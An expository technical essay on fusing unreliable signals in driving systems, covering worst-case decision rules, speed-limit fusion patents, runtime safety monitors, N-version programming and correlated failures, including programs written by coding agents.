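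A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability. Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that an agent that knows only this probability and wants the best guaranteed outcome should choose the action whose worst result across the list is least bad. For any other policy, there is a possible world in which the true answer is always the one that gives it the worst result. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds the condition that the list must contain the truth at least half the time. Three readings of a speed limit can serve as such a list, because the true limit is on it unless all three are wrong. But the theorem supports the most cautious action, which is not necessarily driving at the lowest reading.

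Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent should always act on definite probabilities, reject worst-case rules, arguing that they throw away information. Denœux gives an example with five investments and three economic scenarios. One stock would pay 37, 25 or 23 depending on the scenario, and another 22, 76 or 25. Maximin selects the first because its worst result is 23, one point higher than the second's, even though it pays 51 points less in the second scenario. An investor maximizing expected value would choose the first stock over the second only if they thought the first scenario was more than three times as likely as the second.

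Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the maximin principle leads to absurd decisions. Taken literally, it would rule out every car journey, since the worst outcome of any journey is a fatal crash. Engineers avoid this only by deciding which possibilities are too remote to count, which a Bayesian would call a judgement of probability.

The objection is persuasive when the agent has some evidence about the odds, as it nearly always does, but weaker when the agent has none. A Bayesian would then naturally treat every possibility as equally likely, but the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. In Denœux's example, equal odds favour the second stock. If the first scenario is split in two according to whether there is life on Mars, equal odds over the resulting four scenarios favour a different stock, though nothing relevant has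 changed. A car that averages its signals has the same weakness if two of its maps are copies of one database.

Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, with more weight on the worst the more pessimistic the decision-maker is. Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow later showed that some plausible conditions for choice under complete ignorance make only the worst and best outcomes relevant, which gives a reason to ignore the outcomes in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* judges the pure worst-case rule too pessimistic. It also describes a rule that averages the expected result under the agent's best guess with the worst case, giving the expected result more weight the more confident the agent is in that guess.

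This mixture is still cautious. Suppose the car's best guess is a 95% probability that 85 is right, as it might be on a fast rural highway, and its worst case allows any probability. It should then drive at 85 only if it puts more than about 96% of the weight on its best guess. Otherwise, it should drive at 39.5.

A third compromise discards probabilities that have too little evidence behind them and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. This seems the most useful for a car, because it lets the designer ignore a 5 mph reading on a motorway, where such a limit hardly ever exists, and still take the lower of two believable readings. However, the designer has to decide in advance what counts as believable.

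### Being conservative about certainty

In robotics, an estimate is often called "conservative" in another sense, which *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) defines as not underestimating the error. The estimate itself can be high, low or in the middle.

The usual danger in averaging is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose two systems estimate the distance to the car ahead as 20 and 22 metres, each with a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). If their errors are independent, the average is 21 metres with a variance of 0.5. If both systems rely on the same sensor and share its errors completely, the variance of the average is still 1. An agent that wrongly assumes independence will then keep too small a margin. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the reuse of map data as a case where the correlation is often unknown.

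*Covariance intersection* is a way of combining estimates that is safe whatever the correlation. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, choose a weight w between 0 and 1 and compute

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P (w x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) x₂/P₂)

The formula for independent estimates adds 1/P₁ and 1/P₂, treating both as wholly new evidence. Covariance intersection first multiplies these terms by w and 1 − w, so the weights sum to 1. In the example, this gives a variance of 1 for any w. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses this case to show that the method gives no gain in precision when the correlation is unknown. With w at one half, the combined estimate is 21 metres and its 10% quantile is 19.7 metres. Assuming independence would raise that quantile to 20.1 metres.

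For a single number like this, the method never improves on the better of the two estimates. It becomes useful when estimating several quantities at once, where P₁ and P₂ are matrices. For example, a camera might locate a pedestrian with a variance of 1 from side to side and 9 in depth, and a radar with a variance of 9 from side to side and 1 in depth. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, much better than either sensor's weak direction. Assuming the errors are independent would give 0.9, which could be badly overconfident.

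*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the result is guaranteed to be conservative only if the input estimates are conservative. If a camera reports a variance of 1 when its true variance is 50, the method will not detect the error.

It also wastes information. *State Estimation* (2026) objects that it treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use any independent evidence in them. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) finds the method's error bound very loose in numerical examples, and proposes combining the estimates in the way that is best for the worst possible correlation. Measuring the correlation, where possible, works better than either method.

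Covariance intersection can't replace the minimum rule because it addresses a different problem. If the map value is 35 mph, the camera reading is 85 mph and their stated variances are equal, covariance intersection with equal weights returns 60 mph.

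## How driving systems combine the map, the sign and the traffic

Engineers have been combining maps with sign-reading cameras since at least 2007. Some of their designs calculate the most probable speed limit, and others let one source lower the limit but never raise it. The choice between them depends on how each source tends to fail.

A stored map omits some speed limits. *Multi-Modal Speed Limit Assistant*, a Siemens patent (Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, 2014), lists those on electronic signs that change with the traffic or weather, temporary limits at roadworks, and the limits on many rural roads. A car may also look up the wrong road. *Navigation and Speed Signs Recognition Fusion for Enhanced Vehicle Location* (Lauffenburger, Bradai and colleagues) attributes this partly to poor satellite reception and partly to maps that reduce each road to its centreline.

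A camera detects current road signs, but the car still has to work out whether each sign applies to it. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns about signs between a main road and its exit, and signs on other vehicles. *Joint Interpretation of On-Board Vision and Static GPS Cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) points out that a small plate under a sign may restrict it to certain vehicles or to one lane.

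*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measures how closely traffic follows the law by scoring cars in Waymo's driving data against the mapped speed limit. A car at or below the limit scores 1, and a faster car scores the limit divided by its speed. One scene averaged about 0.97, which could mean that every car was 3% over the limit or that one car in ten was nearly 50% over it.

The same method leaves out cars travelling below 80% of the limit, because they may be parked or stuck in congestion. Slow traffic is therefore poor evidence of a low limit, which is a problem for the minimum rule if traffic speed is one of its estimates. If every car treated the speed of its neighbours as a limit, none would speed up first when a queue cleared. Perhaps for this reason, none of the speed-limit designs below uses traffic speed.

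### Errors with a common cause

The three signals are less independent than they look. Google says it takes some of the speed limits in Google Maps from local governments and uses AI to read others from Street View and third-party images. Mobileye uses crowdsourced data to build the maps it supplies for speed assistance. If sign-reading software confuses two signs, the same error can enter the map, and a car that checks its camera against the map may get the same wrong limit from both. A map made last month gives some protection against tape applied to a sign yesterday, but none against a sign that has always been confusing.

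The speed of traffic can reflect these errors too. If a road crew forgets to take down a temporary sign, the camera will read it and some drivers will obey it. Many drivers also have a navigation app that displays the map's limit, so a mistake in the map can affect how fast they go.

In their test drives, Bargeton and colleagues found a case where the map and the camera made the same error. A car left an 80 km/h road by an exit where the limit was 50. The satellite position was slightly off, so the map still placed the car on the main road. The camera then detected an 80 sign to the left of the exit lane that applied only to the main road. Both errors occurred because the two roads were close together. Since both signals gave 80, taking the minimum also gave 80 instead of 50, as would any weighting of the two.

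The prototype solved the problem by using earlier detections. It had already read a 50 sign with an exit arrow, and a separate program that followed the lane markings had detected the car moving into the exit lane. From then on, the system accepted only lower speed limits, so it ignored the 80 and kept the 50. It could go back to the map's limit once its own reading was too old, provided that no nearby road had a different limit.

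### Calculating the most probable limit

The Siemens patent combines the two sources using Bayes' rule. For each possible limit, the system multiplies how well the camera image fits that limit by how plausible the limit is given the map:

P(limit | image, map) ∝ P(image | limit) × P(limit | map)

The system then picks the limit with the highest product of camera score and map weight. In the patent's example, a car passes an 80 km/h sign, but the camera scores 60 at 0.50 and 80 at 0.45. The map lists 80, so 80 gets a weight of 1.0 and 60 gets 0.7.

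60 km/h: 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35

80 km/h: 0.45 × 1.0 = 0.45

The system correctly chooses 80. Taking the minimum of the map's limit and the camera's best guess would have given 60. With these weights, the map decides the outcome only when the camera's scores are close. The system still chooses a lower reading if the camera scores it more than about 1.4 times as high as the mapped limit, so it can respond to a new roadworks sign. But picking the most likely limit ignores how harmful each error would be. If 60 and 80 are the only candidates, 60 still has a 44% chance of being right, and the quantile rule would choose it if speeding were just 1.5 times as harmful as driving too slowly.

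The patent's model is more cautious than this example suggests. It gives zero probability to every limit above the mapped one, so no camera reading can raise the limit above the map's. This assumes that real limits differ from the map mainly at roadworks and electronic signs, where they tend to be lower. According to the patent, this stops a car in a city from mistaking a 40 sign for a 90. It would also have ruled out McAfee's 85 reading if the map had listed 35.

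A zero can itself cause trouble when the map is out of date. Suppose the authorities have raised a limit from 80 to 100 km/h. The camera scores the new sign 0.97 for 100, 0.02 for 10 and 0.005 for 80 (invented figures). The zero rules out 100. The product is 0.014 for 10 and 0.005 for 80, so the system chooses 10 km/h. Capping the camera's answer at the mapped limit would have given 80.

Lauffenburger and colleagues used *belief functions*, also known as Dempster-Shafer theory, which let a source leave part of its confidence uncommitted. They tested the method in a car from the parts maker Valeo on a motorway with a 110 km/h sign. The map gave 50, because its database marked the area as urban. In a simplified version, the map puts 0.5 on a limit of 50 and leaves 0.5 as "don't know", while the camera puts 0.8 on 110 and leaves 0.2. Multiplying each pair gives four results:

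| | Camera: 110 (0.8) | Camera: don't know (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Map: 50 (0.5) | Contradiction: 0.40 | 50: 0.10 |
| Map: don't know (0.5) | 110: 0.40 | Don't know: 0.10 |

Dempster's rule discards the weight on contradictory combinations and scales up the remaining weights until they add to 1. That leaves a weight of 0.67 on a speed limit of 110 and 0.17 on 50. The full calculation in the paper put 0.72 on 110, above the 0.6 the researchers required to accept an answer. The minimum rule would have slowed the car to 50 on a motorway.

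The arithmetic is the same with 35 in place of 50 and 85 in place of 110, so a Tesla using this method would accept the 85 from the taped sign. The method favors the source with higher confidence, and a camera can report very high confidence in its reading of an altered sign. In both cases, the only indication that something was wrong was the 0.40 that Dempster's rule discarded.

### A rule that only lowers the limit

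Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars, took a simpler approach in a patent application filed in January 2023, *Handling Unmapped Speed Limit Signs* (2024). The car compares each sign it detects with the signs on its map. It treats a sign as unmapped if the map doesn't contain it or has a different number for it. An unmapped sign can lower the mapped limit but never raise it, so the car uses

min(mapped limit, unmapped sign)

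This is the minimum rule with two signals. Most of the application covers where the lower limit applies and when it ends, which the formula does not specify.

In its main example, the map gives 45 mph for a road with two lanes each way, and the car detects a 35 mph sign that is not on the map. The software finds the nearest lane that faces the sign and searches forward along the same road, stopping after a set number of intersections. It changes the limit to 35 for both lanes in that direction and leaves the oncoming lanes at 45. The car keeps to 35 after it passes the sign and can no longer detect it.

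A camera can often tell that a distant sign is a speed limit before it can read the number. If 25, 30 and 35 are about equally likely, Argo's car slows to 25 in one version and to 10–20 mph below the mapped limit in another. Choosing 25 applies the minimum rule to the possible readings of a single sign. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) instead describes a system that accepts a roadworks limit only after tracking the sign for at least 15 frames, with at least 80% consistency in the reading. This prevents needless braking when a reading flickers, but it delays the response to a real sign. The consistency check would not have caught McAfee's tape if the camera misread the sign the same way in every frame.

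Argo's car needs better evidence to speed up again. The restriction ends if the car turns off the road or confidently detects a mapped sign that confirms the map's limit. If it meets another unmapped sign, that sign sets the new restriction. For a reading to count as confident, it must pass three tests:

1. The total probability that the object is a speed limit sign of some kind is above a threshold.
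2. Among speed limits alone, the probability of the likeliest number is above a threshold.
3. The likeliest number is sufficiently more probable than the runner-up.

Suppose the car is driving at 25 because of an unmapped sign and approaches a sign that the map lists as 45. The camera gives a 50% probability to 45, 40% to 35, and 10% to the object not being a speed limit sign. The object is therefore 90% likely to be a speed limit sign and, if it is one, 56% likely (50/90) to read 45, but 45 is only 1.25 times as likely as 35. If the third test requires a ratio of 2, the car stays at 25. Doubt about a number is enough to slow the car down or keep it from speeding up. Some versions also lift the restriction after a set distance or number of intersections, while others keep it indefinitely.

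The one-way rule would be a nuisance if the car slowed every day for a speed limit on a billboard, so Argo proposed a shared list of known false signs. When vehicles repeatedly report an unmapped sign that turns out not to be real, a remote operator or a map analyst can add it to the list so that cars ignore it. In this design, only the list can overrule a low reading, so errors in it could be dangerous. In some versions, the car ignores any sign inside an outlined area around the false one, so it could miss a genuine sign that someone later puts up in front of the billboard.

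The car can adopt a higher legal limit only from the map. It logs each unmapped sign, and analysts can review the logs and add the permanent signs to the map. Until they do, the car drives at the old, lower limit. On Valeo's motorway, where the map was wrong, the rule would have kept the car at 50.

A patent application shows what a company wanted to protect, and does not prove that any car used the method. The same caution applies to Silver, Chaudhari and Kershaw (2023), in *Autonomous vehicle system configured to respond to temporary speed limit signs*, a patent that Waymo holds. (A later section covers how accurately cars on sale determine the limit, and the European rules on this.)

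### Monitors that can only restrict

The same one-way arrangement can govern a whole driving program. In the *Simplex architecture*, from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple controller that engineers can check thoroughly stands by. If a monitor detects that the machine is getting close to a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover, the simple controller takes over. The design can therefore tolerate faults in the complex controller, because it switches control while the simple one can still correct them.

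*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the effect of a similar layer on a self-driving car whose planner had learned from data. The layer replaced the planner's trajectory when, for example, it left the drivable surface or would hit another road user. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. However, passive behaviour increased by 29.5% because the car drove more conservatively.

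A monitor needs the positions of obstacles, which are harder to determine for a car than for many other machines. A monitor that relies on the planner's perception system will approve a path through a pedestrian that system missed, but one with its own perception system may no longer be simple. *Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor is insufficient for autonomous vehicles and proposes a different architecture. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) keeps a separate, non-AI perception path as a fallback for an AI-based one.

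The fallback also has to be safe. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a design that selects among several complete driving channels, so a car can switch to another planner instead of getting stuck on its fallback path. If every channel and the fallback face an almost immediate, unreasonable risk, the design still does not select the least dangerous option. Always retreating to the fallback is cautious only if the fallback is the cautious action, and in that situation it may not be.

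### Needing two sensors to agree

BMW rejected the minimum rule for emergency braking in Personal Pilot L3, a commercially available system that lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version of the system's architecture, with separate channels for camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each channel checks whether an obstacle is too close, and the emergency brake operates only if at least two of the three request it. If only the lidar channel detects a stopped car, the emergency brake does not operate, although the channel that normally drives the car may still brake.

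In the real system, the normal driving channel combines all the sensors. The car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more safety constraints, each computed from one sensor channel.

Werling and colleagues treat unnecessary emergency braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), however, argues that braking for an imaginary object is uncomfortable but causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers follow too closely, so BMW's choice seems right for hard braking. Argo could accept more false alarms because driving 35 mph on a 45 mph road is much milder than braking hard.

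Separate channels also make testing easier. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Demonstrating that rate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure.

Mobileye, the supplier of the camera that McAfee fooled, also argues against letting any single sensor trigger the brakes on its own. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) reports Mobileye's estimate that this would triple unnecessary braking, in line with the arithmetic for independent detectors. But a majority vote works only for yes-or-no questions. Three systems that estimate a lane's position may give three slightly different answers, with no majority.

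*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz published by Mobileye, proposes a scheme called *primary-guardian-fallback*. The primary system predicts where the lane is, and the guardian judges whether that prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback system's prediction.

Let each of the three systems fail independently with probability ε. The car gets a wrong answer if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, which has probability ε². It also gets one if the guardian rejects the primary, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is wrong too. Adding these cases gives

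ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

This is exactly the error rate of a two-of-three vote, about three in a million when ε is one in a thousand.

The scheme can loosen a restriction as well as tighten one, because the fallback's answer can be less cautious than the primary's. Suppose Mobileye's scheme governed the speed limit, a use the slides don't describe. If dirt made the primary read a 35 mph sign as 5, the guardian could reject that reading and the fallback could restore 35, whereas the minimum rule would leave the car at 5. But if the primary correctly read 35, a faulty guardian and a faulty fallback could raise the limit to 85, which the minimum rule would not allow.

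The calculation also depends on the guardian and the fallback failing independently. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* criticises designs that merge every sensor into one model of the world, and describes how the company keeps its cameras separate from its radar and lidar. If a system used one map both to check the camera's speed-limit reading and to replace it, a single map error would be enough to produce a wrong answer. On Valeo's motorway, that map would have rejected the camera's correct 110 and supplied 50. The failure rate would then be close to ε rather than 3ε².

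## Independent failure in theory and in N-version programming

Mobileye's error rate of 3ε² comes from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the three systems fail independently. Designers hope to get independence by having separate teams build the components or by building them in different ways, but neither approach guarantees it.

*Separate development* means that different people built the components without consulting each other. *Diversity* means building the components differently so that they fail on different inputs. Two teams that never meet can still choose the same method, so separate development does not ensure diversity. *Statistical independence* concerns the failures themselves. Failures A and B are independent if

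P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

When two components fail independently, knowing that one has failed on an input doesn't help you predict whether the other has. You can check for independence directly by running both on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. A map and a camera work in completely different ways, yet both gave 80 km/h at the motorway exit where the limit was 50.

### N-version programming

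An *N-version system* runs several separately built programs that do the same task and combines their outputs by a rule, usually a majority vote. Chen and Avizienis proposed building software this way in the late 1970s. Spare hardware protects against parts that wear out, but copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so each version needs its own programmers.

If the versions fail independently, a majority vote among three of them has the same low error rate as Mobileye's scheme. Avizienis expected that companies could then release trustworthy software sooner and spend less on checking it. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), note a suggestion that companies could buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this depended on separate programmers rarely making similar errors, which Avizienis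 called the "fundamental conjecture" of the method.

Some early systems used only two versions and reacted when they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, the computers controlling the slats and flaps disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long, and the crew relied on backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the results differed. The railway's rule is the minimum rule applied to two programs, since red is the cautious output.

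A pair like this can be safer than three versions with a majority vote. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, supposes that each version has a 10% chance of being faulty. There is then a 1% chance that both versions in a pair are faulty, and a 2.8% chance that at least two of three are. But the pair stops the trains whenever either version is wrong. The calculation also assumes that a fault in one version does not make a fault in another more likely.

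### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, tested the independence assumption. They gave 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, the same specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all wrote in Pascal and could consult any reference books, but they could not discuss the project with each other.

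Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

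The programs failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 cases of two or more programs failing, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the calculation. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

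The published counts also show how much protection the extra versions gave. The table averages over every pair or trio of the 27 programs.

| System | It fails if | Failures per million inputs | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | It fails | 702 | 702 |
| Two versions | Both fail | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three versions with a vote | At least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |
| Three versions | All three fail | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

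The rows in which every version must fail are the closest to the minimum rule, though the match is loose because a failure here could be an error in any direction. Adding a second version cut failures by a factor of 54, a large benefit, but the factor would have been nearly 2,000 if the versions failed independently. When all three versions must fail, assuming independence underestimates the failure rate by a factor of about 7,000. So an independence calculation becomes less accurate as a designer adds components, even though the system gets safer.

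Some pairs were much worse than the average. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written 3,000 miles away in California, failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. Adding version 20 as a backup for version 8 would have given no protection.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. You can't tell how often two programs will fail together just from knowing that they share a fault. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Another task was to check whether three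 points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle they form can be 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly because it was a class project with small programs, no imposed development standards and too little testing. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the million-input run. They also said they had obtained different results in their own experiments at UCLA.

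Knight and Leveson responded around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They point out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, by Kelly, the average version failed on 27% of its inputs, although the inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. Knight and Leveson's students had tested their own programs, and the 200 extra tests were only a condition for entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson also found no evidence that the UCLA flight-control study, which had different results, had tested independence. It counted identical faults, but what matters is how often programs fail together, and different faults can also cause that.

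They also thought the UCLA process might reduce diversity. The flight-control specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms in detail, while their own specification described only what the program had to do. A NASA group that included Kelly had since tested 20 programs, developed in much the same way as UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

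Knight and Leveson gave too little weight to one of Joseph's objections. He argued that if two of three versions fail with different wrong answers, the vote produces no majority, so the system does not act on a wrong answer. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. This is true of an aircraft's flight controls, which must keep working, but it is less convincing for a railway that can turn its signals red or a car that can slow down when its estimates disagree.

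The critics were partly right about quality. Bishop reports that the University of Iowa and Rockwell used a stricter process in a later flight-control experiment, and an average trio of programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program. In the NASA experiment, the improvement was only fourfold because many programs shared nearly identical faults. Stricter methods reduced shared faults, but the trios still failed more often than they would have if their programs had failed independently.

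Bishop also suggests that the anti-missile problem may be close to a worst case because of *error masking*. Suppose two programs each raise an alarm if any of several conditions is true, and each has an unrelated fault that sometimes makes it evaluate one condition as true when it is false. If another condition is true, the alarm is correct anyway and the error is hidden. The error is visible only when the alarm should be off, which happens for both programs at the same time because they receive the same input. If the alarm should be off on 1% of inputs, the two programs will visibly fail together 100 times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent, even though their internal errors are independent.

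Taking a minimum also hides errors. Even if the map often gives too high a limit, its errors don't affect the final limit while the camera gives a lower one. Engineers who look only at the final limit may therefore not discover how unreliable the map is until the camera fails too.

### Why separately written programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why programs written in complete isolation should be expected to fail together, a year before Knight and Leveson published their results in a journal. Of all the programs that a population of programmers might write for the same specification, let θ(x) be the fraction that fail on input x. θ is close to zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

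Now pick two programs at random and run both on x. Because the programmers worked separately, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). For this one input the failures really are independent. To get the overall rate, average over all the inputs that the programs will meet, weighting each by how often it occurs. Writing E for the average,

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

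P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that half of all programs would fail on a hard 0.2% of inputs, and that none would fail on the rest. The average failure rate is

E[θ] = 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001

and independence predicts that two programs fail together at a rate of 0.001², or one in a million. The true rate is

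E[θ²] = 0.5² × 0.002 = 0.0005

which is 500 times higher. Once one program has failed, an observer knows that the input is one of the hard ones, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 0.1% to 50%.

Each additional program only halves the rate at which all of them fail. It would take 11 programs to bring that rate below one in a million, the rate two programs would have if their failures were independent. Nobody in this example copied anyone else, and no two programs need to contain the same fault.

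Program failures can be dependent even when the failure rate is low on every input. Eckhardt and Lee gave an example in which no more than 10% of programs fail on any input, and the average failure rate is 0.02%. A majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

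Majority voting can even make errors more likely. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a vote among three randomly chosen programs is wrong there 65% of the time, and a vote among a very large number is almost always wrong. But the chance that every program fails falls from 60% with one program to 22% with three and 8% with five. The minimum rule misses a hazard only when every signal misses it, so adding a signal can never make a miss more likely, however hard the input.

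The same reasoning applies to speed limits if each input is a road and θ is the chance that a signal reads too high there. The road with a new limit and a hidden sign is a hard input for every signal. But the formula describes an average over possible programs or signals, and a particular pair whose failures happen not to overlap can fail together less often than an independent pair would.

### Choosing deliberately different methods

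Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), allowing the designer to use two different development methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates of the two methods on each input, then

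P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To see how different the methods have to be, suppose that each method has its own set of hard inputs, 0.2% of the total, on which half of its programs fail.

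| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Rate at which both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0005 | 500 times |
| Half | 0.00025 | 250 times |
| One in ten | 0.00005 | 50 times |
| One in 500 | 0.000001 | Equal |
| None | 0 | Never fail together |

Even a small overlap leaves the failures strongly correlated. But reducing the overlap to one in ten makes joint failures ten times rarer, so a designer can gain a lot from diversity without reaching independence.

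Negative correlation does occur in practice. In an experiment called PODS, three teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. Bishop describes a follow-up in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off to measure how often pairs caused failures together. Some pairs never caused failures together, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other only a correct 1 into a 0.

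The minimum rule could exploit errors like these. If a camera erred only by reading the speed limit too high, and estimates based on traffic speed erred only by being too low, the lower of the two would never exceed the true limit. Real signals don't err so consistently in one direction, but the example suggests that designers should ask which way each signal errs as well as how often.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the evidence in *Modeling software design diversity* and concluded that diversity clearly gives some improvement over a single version, though researchers disagree about how much. Working out the reliability of a particular system remains difficult because its designers cannot simply multiply the versions' failure rates.

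### The beta factor

Hardware engineers face a similar problem with *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several components. The event might be a flood, or a technician miscalibrating every sensor in the same way. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

The simplest allowance for such events is the *beta factor*, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that all n fail is approximately

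βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers common causes and does not depend on n. The second covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and it shrinks quickly as n grows.

Suppose each signal gives too high a speed limit on one road in a hundred, or 10,000 in a million. The table shows how many roads in a million would get too high a limit from every signal.

| Number of signals | Independent (β = 0) | β = 1% | β = 5% |
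|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 590 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 501 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 | 500 |

With a β of 5%, the rate cannot fall below 500 in a million, however many signals the car has. The second signal removes most of the danger, the third helps a little and the fourth does almost nothing, but each adds needless slowing. Two signals with a β of 1% are safer than any number with a β of 5%. Once the car has two signals, a designer usually gains more by removing a shared cause of failure than by adding another signal. For instance, the map should not get its speed limits from the same sign-reading software as the camera.

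Engineers often assume a β of between 1% and 10% for sensors. Common-cause failures are usually too rare to measure in a single plant, so engineers tend to choose the value using a checklist that covers factors such as how far apart the sensors are, whether they use different technologies and whether the same person maintains them. The value is therefore partly a judgement, which limits how reliable the floor in the table is.

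The formula is also crude, because it assumes that a common cause disables every component or none. On the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao, two sensors froze and the third did not. Knight and Leveson's programs don't fit the formula well either. Two programs both failed on 13 inputs in a million, which corresponds to a β of about 1.8%. The formula would then predict that three programs all fail at almost the same rate, but they did so on only 1.1 inputs in a million. A third version was still useful because a hard input made only some of the programs fail. More elaborate models let one cause affect two components but not a third, but they require more numbers to be estimated.

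### Programs written by language models

The main practical obstacle to N-version programming was the extra work, since three versions take roughly three times as much as one. Language models can now write many versions with little human effort, and in 2026 three groups of researchers tested whether those versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's anti-missile experiment from the original specification, with AI agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs. More than half of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed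 independently.

That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the students' ratio of ten, but it understates how similar the programs were, because each input counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. When Ron and colleagues looked at each language separately, they found 419 joint failures in all three. For the 13 Pascal programs, independence predicts fewer than three.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points are almost in a straight line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems. Among pairs of programs in different languages, there were 146 in which both programs sometimes failed, and in 81 of these the two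 programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

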